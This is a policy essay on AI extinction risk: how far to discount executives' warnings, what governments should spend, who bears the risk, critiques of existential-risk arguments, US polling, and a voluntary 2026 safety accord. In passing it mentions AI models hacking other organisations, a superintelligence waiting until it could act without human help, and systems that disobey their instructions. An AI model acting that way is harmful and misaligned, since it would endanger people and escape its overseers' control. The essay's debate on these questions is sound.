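### How much to discount a warning

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives one. A warning is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Let *p* be how likely you thought the danger was before hearing the warning, and *L* be how many times likelier the warning is if the danger is real. Your belief afterwards should be

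*p* × *L* / ( *p* × *L* + 1 − *p* )

Suppose that you start at 5%. An AI executive has a motive to exaggerate, so you think there is an 80% chance that he would give the warning if the danger were real and a 40% chance that he would give it anyway. The warning is then twice as likely if the danger is real, and your belief should rise to

0.05 × 2 / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95) = 0.095, or about 9.5%

A professor with no stake in the companies might be less likely to speak up in either case, say 60% if the danger is real and 10% if it isn't. Her warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, and would raise your belief to

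0.05 × 6 / (0.05 × 6 + 0.95) = 0.24, or 24%

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often executives or professors give false warnings about extinction. But some conclusions hold whatever the figures are. If you think an executive would give the warning whether or not AI is dangerous, *L* is 1 and your belief stays at 5%, so complete distrust is a reason to ignore the warning but not to worry less. Your belief would fall only if the executive were more likely to give the warning when AI is safe than when it is dangerous, and even the marketing theory doesn't require that.

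The same discount applies to reassurance. Suppose the head of a chip company has a 90% chance of saying there is nothing to worry about if AI is safe, and a 60% chance if it is not. *L* is then 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, so his reassurance should lower your belief only from 5% to about 3.4%. People who dismiss Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should also dismiss Huang's reassurances, because he sells the chips.

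Additional signatures on a warning are also weaker evidence than they seem. If three executives gave warnings independently, and each warning was twice as likely if the danger were real than if it were not, together they would raise a belief of 5% to about 30%. In practice, the heads of AI companies read the same research, hire each other's staff and have similar financial interests. If the second and third executives would always have followed the first, their warnings add no evidence, and the belief stays at the 9.5% justified by the first warning alone. The right figure is presumably between the two, which is one reason a warning from outside the industry is stronger evidence than another from inside it.

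A speaker's past statements and actions can change the discount. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, so he had no company to promote. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. Jensen asked for taxes and supervision that would apply to his own firm. None of this proves they were right, but each fact makes the warning a little less likely to be a sales pitch and so should raise *L*.

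Distrust also affects whether people think the companies would prevent the danger if it were real. Suppose one person trusts them, is persuaded by an executive's warning and now gives a 9.5% chance that AI is dangerous enough to kill everyone unless developers take the right precautions. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they won't, so her estimate of extinction is 0.095 × 0.3, or about 2.9%. Another person ignores the warning and stays at 5%, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the companies would cut corners, so his estimate is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. He believes the executive less but is more worried, which is the pattern Bullock and colleagues found.

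## Arguments over whether the public should share the concern

People who argue about whether everyone should be concerned about extinction often treat three separate claims as one: that the danger is likely enough to matter, that ordinary people ought to worry about it, and that they ought to have a say in how much risk developers take. A person can accept some of these and reject others. An airline passenger can reasonably give no thought to engine failure and still expect safety rules that the airline did not write. Similarly, the case for giving the public a say over AI is stronger than the case for asking people to worry, and it holds even if extinction is fairly unlikely.

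### How likely the danger has to be

Governments often have to decide how much to spend on preventing unlikely deaths. Their main tool is the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

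The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used a rounder value of $10 million, at which avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. To turn this into a budget, he multiplied three numbers:

spending on safety / everything else = effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

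The effectiveness of 0.01 means that spending 1% more would cut the risk by 0.01% of its size. The risk is a 1% chance of extinction over the next two decades, and an average American's remaining life is valued at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives spending of about 1.8% of national income each year. Without counting future generations, Jones's full model usually gave at least 1% and averaged more than 8%. It gave less than 1% mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

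Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so the exact percentages mean little. But they suggest that even a risk well below the 5% median in the 2023 survey of researchers would matter.

Judith Chevalier, an economist who responded to Jones, found his main conclusion hard to dispute but doubted that governments would act on it. Her paper, *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), examines US spending on asteroid deflection. She roughly estimates that $3 billion cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. Across 340 million people, that spending implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. Yet in a 2023 poll she cites, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. Low spending on a danger is therefore poor evidence that the public thinks it unimportant.

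### Who bears the risk and who gains

If AI killed everyone, people with no shares in AI companies would lose as much as the owners. If it went well, most of the profits would go to the owners. Suppose that developing advanced AI carries a 2% chance of killing everyone, a figure chosen only for illustration. A teacher expects AI to be worth $50,000 to her through cheaper services, and an investor expects his shares to gain $100 million. Each receives the gain only by surviving, so the value of going ahead is

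0.98 × gain − 0.02 × $14.2 million

| | Teacher | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if AI goes well | $50,000 | $100 million |
| Gain multiplied by the 98% chance of survival | $49,000 | $98 million |
| Cost of a 2% chance of dying | $284,000 | $284,000 |
| Value of going ahead | −$235,000 | +$97.7 million |
| Highest risk worth taking | 0.35% | 88% |

The teacher should refuse and the investor should accept. If the investor decides, he weighs his gain against a cost to himself of $284,000. The same cost to each of 340 million Americans totals about $97 trillion, more than three years of the country's economic output.

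Investors would die too, unlike the owner of a factory that pollutes a river, who can live upstream. The example already accounts for this objection by counting the investor's own death, and he still accepts the risk because his gain is 2,000 times the teacher's.

A better objection is that rich people will pay more to stay alive. If everyone values their remaining life at 180 years of their own consumption, as in Jones's figures, a 2% risk is as bad as losing 3.6 years of consumption. That is $18 million for an investor who spends $5 million a year, who would still accept the risk, but $180 million for one who spends $50 million a year, who would refuse it. The conflict of interest is therefore probably worst among people who stand to become much richer than they are now, such as founders and early employees, and weaker among established billionaires.

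The valuation was also designed for much smaller risks. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), people weigh the risk of injury and death in everyday choices, such as which job to take or product to buy. A 2% chance of death is 200 times the 1-in-10,000 risk used above, and it would be strange to assume that people want exactly 200 times as much money to accept it. Hardly anyone would accept an 88% chance of dying for $100 million. People probably demand more for each extra percentage point as the risk grows, which gives the teacher more reason to refuse and makes the investor less certain to accept.

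The example's biggest weakness is that it counts only money. Jones found in earlier work that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI made people live longer. Suppose a 70-year-old has a 20% chance of dying within ten years, and AI would halve it. That 10-point gain is five times the 2% risk of extinction. A 20-year-old with a 1% chance of dying in the same period can gain at most one point. On purely selfish grounds, a sick pensioner with no shares might want developers to hurry, while a healthy young shareholder might not. Such disagreements are a reason to involve more people in the decision, since investors' interests are a poor guide to how old and young people would settle them.

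### Consent and the judgement of insiders

Another argument for a public say is that nobody outside the companies agreed to the risk. Most Americans now use AI, but signing up for a chatbot does not mean accepting a risk of death on behalf of people who never use one.

However, requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict. Roads and power stations also kill people who never agreed to them, and under that rule a single objector could block any of them. Societies usually let elected governments set limits on such risks that apply to everyone. By that standard, the objection to AI development is that companies have made many of the important decisions before any government set such limits.

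Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported on Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to potential buyers. In it, the company set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who read this could decline to buy the shares but would still face the risk, along with everyone else.

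Some evidence also suggests that companies judge risk badly when delay is expensive. Basu cited a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other organisations. But he also reported that Altman had postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could make "confident safety decisions". Insiders with money at stake can choose caution, but everyone else has to rely on them to do so.

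### Whether extinction is too unlikely or too vague

Soon after the one-sentence statement of May 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue superintelligence was possible but extremely unlikely. Three of the four are academics in Montreal. The other, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, so any reason to discount warnings from people who profit from AI also applies to his reassurance.

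They considered three ways one species causes another's extinction: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. They thought none of these applied to AI. People supply AI with its electricity and chips, so it does not compete for them. It cannot hunt people unless governments give it control of weapons. People control its effect on the climate. A superintelligence would also need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, so it would want to keep them alive until machines could do all of that work. At each step towards full automation, people could see the danger growing and intervene.

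This is a good reason to expect an AI that wants to survive to wait, but not to expect it never to act. The argument also assumes that whatever kills people cares about its own survival, which might not be true of a person who used AI to design a pathogen or of a system pursuing a badly specified goal. Richards and colleagues used the Late Devonian period to show that intelligence does not decide which species survive. The spread of plants in that period changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three quarters of species. But the plants did not need to compete with those species or hunt them, so the example also illustrates how an extinction could happen as a side effect.

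Checkpoints help only if somebody is watching for them and has the power to stop AI development. Richards and colleagues named mostly physical ones, such as autonomous weapons and automated factories, whereas the events that alarmed people in 2026 were software breaking into computer systems and AI speeding up its own development. Extinction is still a distant prospect by the essay's criteria, but a critic could fairly reply that the list left out the early signs that mattered.

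Richards and colleagues also compared the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, but Jones's calculation uses a finite loss, so it can justify doing very little when the probability is low. Some members of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment put the probability at roughly 1 in 15 million. At that probability and the official value of a life, avoiding the risk is worth 95 cents a person, or about $320 million for the whole United States. That is close to what Chevalier says the country spent on asteroid defence in 2025.

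They asked why anyone who took the wager seriously would not stop all AI research. They suspected that most researchers would reject that, and took this as a sign that researchers did not really believe in the danger. By September 2026, three in ten Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, so many people no longer find the idea absurd. Researchers may also carry on for the reason Coxon gave, that they expect less careful rivals to continue without them.

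The charge of vagueness is fair, because "superintelligence" has no agreed definition. This is a serious problem for drafting laws but a smaller one for judging the danger, since a system might need to surpass people at only a few things, such as hacking and persuasion, to be dangerous. Basu reported that the word became even less precise on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" as its official term for AI in general.

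Others accept that the danger is real but think addressing it can wait. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommended dealing with more urgent harms first, partly because progress seemed to be slowing and there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research as well as an ordinary technician. Little more than a year later, in September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, which undercut that premise. Brookings had also argued that safety measures would become necessary as AI approached human-level intelligence, so its reasoning now supports acting sooner.

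### Whether people are the greater danger

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers, objected to the statement's focus on AI that acts by itself. They argued that a malicious or reckless person using AI could do whatever damage a rogue AI could, and much sooner. In their view, the greatest dangers of technology have come from people who use it to gain power and wealth. They thought the executives who signed the statement were unusually well placed to do this, and that the regulations those executives proposed would strengthen their position.

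In September 2026, 52% of Americans agreed with part of this argument, telling Quinnipiac that they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so. But the argument is about which danger to fear, and it gives the public more reason to get involved. If a few people could use AI to dominate everyone else, those few should not be the only ones deciding how to build it. Lazar and colleagues themselves asked whether there was "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all".

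It is unclear whether most Americans accept the creation of AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. Neither figure is a majority, though some of the remaining respondents may have had no firm opinion. Both questions were about AI in general, and support for building a superintelligence could well be lower.

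Some policies would reduce both dangers. For example, outside auditors could look for models that don't follow their instructions and for executives who misuse the models. Other policies would reduce one danger but increase the other. Lazar and colleagues wrote that if industry leaders believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to national governments. That might slow a race between companies, but it would give governments the kind of power that Lazar and colleagues feared.

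They also wanted attention to go to more urgent problems, such as inequality and threats to freedom. In experiments, headlines about extinction have not made readers less concerned about present harms, though governments and funders may behave differently. The argument about urgency depended on most signatories believing that runaway AI was some way off and would need a major scientific advance, which was a reasonable guess in 2023. Hubinger's 2026 estimate, however, was for the next decade.

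### Whether the public can judge a technical question

A vote cannot determine whether a misaligned AI would kill people. Chevalier asked how the public could judge whether policymakers were spending enough when the probability of disaster is "subjective and uncertain". The polls give her some support, since people's estimates of the risk vary widely with the format of the question.

Her objection applies to estimating a risk, not to deciding whether it is acceptable. An engineer is the right person to estimate the chance that a dam will burst, but the people living below it are better placed to decide whether cheap electricity is worth that chance, because the engineer has no special knowledge of how much they value their homes and lives. AI researchers likewise know more than the teacher about how models behave, but not about what she would risk for $50,000.

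People can also tell whether a risk is acceptable without knowing exactly how large it is. The teacher should refuse any risk above 0.35%, so she does not need to know whether the true figure is 1%, 5% or 20%. She would need to know whether it is 5% or 1 in 15 million, and she has no good way to find out. She can reasonably ask that the people making the estimate have no financial stake in the result.

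Most Americans seem to want independent safety standards for AI. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% said companies should have to meet such standards even if this slowed development. These standards leave the technical work to specialists but take the final decision away from the companies. They aren't a complete solution, because somebody still has to choose the specialists, and few people outside the companies know the most powerful models well.

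### Whether worry does harm

Worrying about extinction does not in itself make it less likely. Richards and colleagues feared that using such an emotive subject to draw attention to AI safety could backfire, and Lazar and colleagues wanted less talk of what to worry about and more of what to do. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that half of Americans were already worried about AI in August 2026, including 48% of those who used it daily. The share who were angry had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

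However, people can be concerned without being distressed, and they have no duty to be frightened. Someone can read about the danger once, support independent safety standards and think no more about it, much as people support fire regulations without dreading a fire every night.

Voters cannot press a government to deal with a danger they have not heard of, so public concern often comes before people have a way to act on it. Lacking a way to act therefore does not justify keeping them uninformed. The same reasoning supports telling people plainly how uncertain the danger is and which decisions are still open, because fear alone does not help them choose between an audit and a ban.

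### What Americans want done

More Americans want AI development to slow down than to stop. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 47% favored slowing it down and 30% favored stopping it until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. The remaining 23% chose one of two other options or had no opinion. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The two answers are closer than they sound, because the stop in Quinnipiac's poll depended on a safety evaluation and could be brief if the evaluation went well.

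Support for slowing AI development also depends on how the question is worded. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% said a slowdown would be good, while 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. So at least 18% worried about the companies' efforts but did not say a slowdown would be good.

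The warnings of September 2026 do not seem to have created the public's wish for a slower pace. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a share of 63%. YouGov (2026) found 65% around the start of June, with majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Ortutay and Sanders reported 64% from the AP-NORC poll published in October. The pollsters gave respondents different answer choices, which could hide a small change, but a majority already thought AI was moving too fast before Coxon resigned.

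| Poll | When | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | Published 8 October 2026 | Speed of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | What US companies should do | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | Required independent safety standards, even if slower | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
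| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by The Straits Times | 17–20 September 2026 | Whether slowing AI would be good | Good 55% |
| Rutgers | August 2026 | Strict or minimal regulation | Strict 59%, minimal 25% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | Speed of AI progress | Too quick 65%, about right 22%, too slow 1% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Speed of AI progress | Too quick 63%, about right 19%, too slow 2%, not sure 16% |

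Some people want to slow AI down for reasons other than fear of extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. A slower pace would suit him and someone worried about superintelligence equally well. They might disagree over a rule that restricted only the most powerful models, because an ordinary self-driving system could still replace him.

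Americans agree less about how to slow AI development. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China, but that they agreed little on who should regulate it. In May 2026, Fox News found voters split 51% to 49% over whether the United States should coordinate its regulation with other countries or act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans opposed it. This division matters particularly for extinction risk, because a slowdown in one country would not protect people from a dangerous system built in another.

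### Who decides now

In the United States, AI companies still make most of the important decisions themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu reported that it was one page long and that Trump called it "morally binding".

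The accord has four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. According to The Straits Times, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems work as designed, and to stop their AI from hacking into other systems. These commitments address some of the failures of that summer. But most Americans wanted companies to be required to meet independent standards, and the accord is voluntary, so companies can stop complying. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

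The public was arguably represented because an elected president signed the accord. Voters can also replace politicians whose policies they dislike, and most adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But AI was a low priority for most voters, so elections are a weak way for them to express a view on it. Companies have other ways to be heard. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman also attended the White House meeting. The donation does not prove that the couple influenced the accord, but few of the people who would share the risk could give that much.

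Some people have sought a more direct say. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, holding signs that call for restrictions. A hearing lets residents and campaigners question decisions in public, but a city has limited power over companies that train their models elsewhere.

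Local opposition to data centres gives residents more leverage, because companies need sites to build on. Richards and colleagues counted the expansion of AI infrastructure among their checkpoints, since "data centers do not build themselves". But few objectors seem to have extinction in mind. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use. A developer could meet those objections with cheaper power and better cooling, or by building in another town, without making its models any safer.

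People outside the United States have even less influence over American companies, though extinction would kill them too. The Straits Times also reported that developing nations at the United Nations had called for a bigger say in AI's future, and that Singapore had proposed a UN convention on AI safety. A convention could give countries with no leading AI companies a formal role, but it would do little to limit the risk unless the countries where those companies operate joined.
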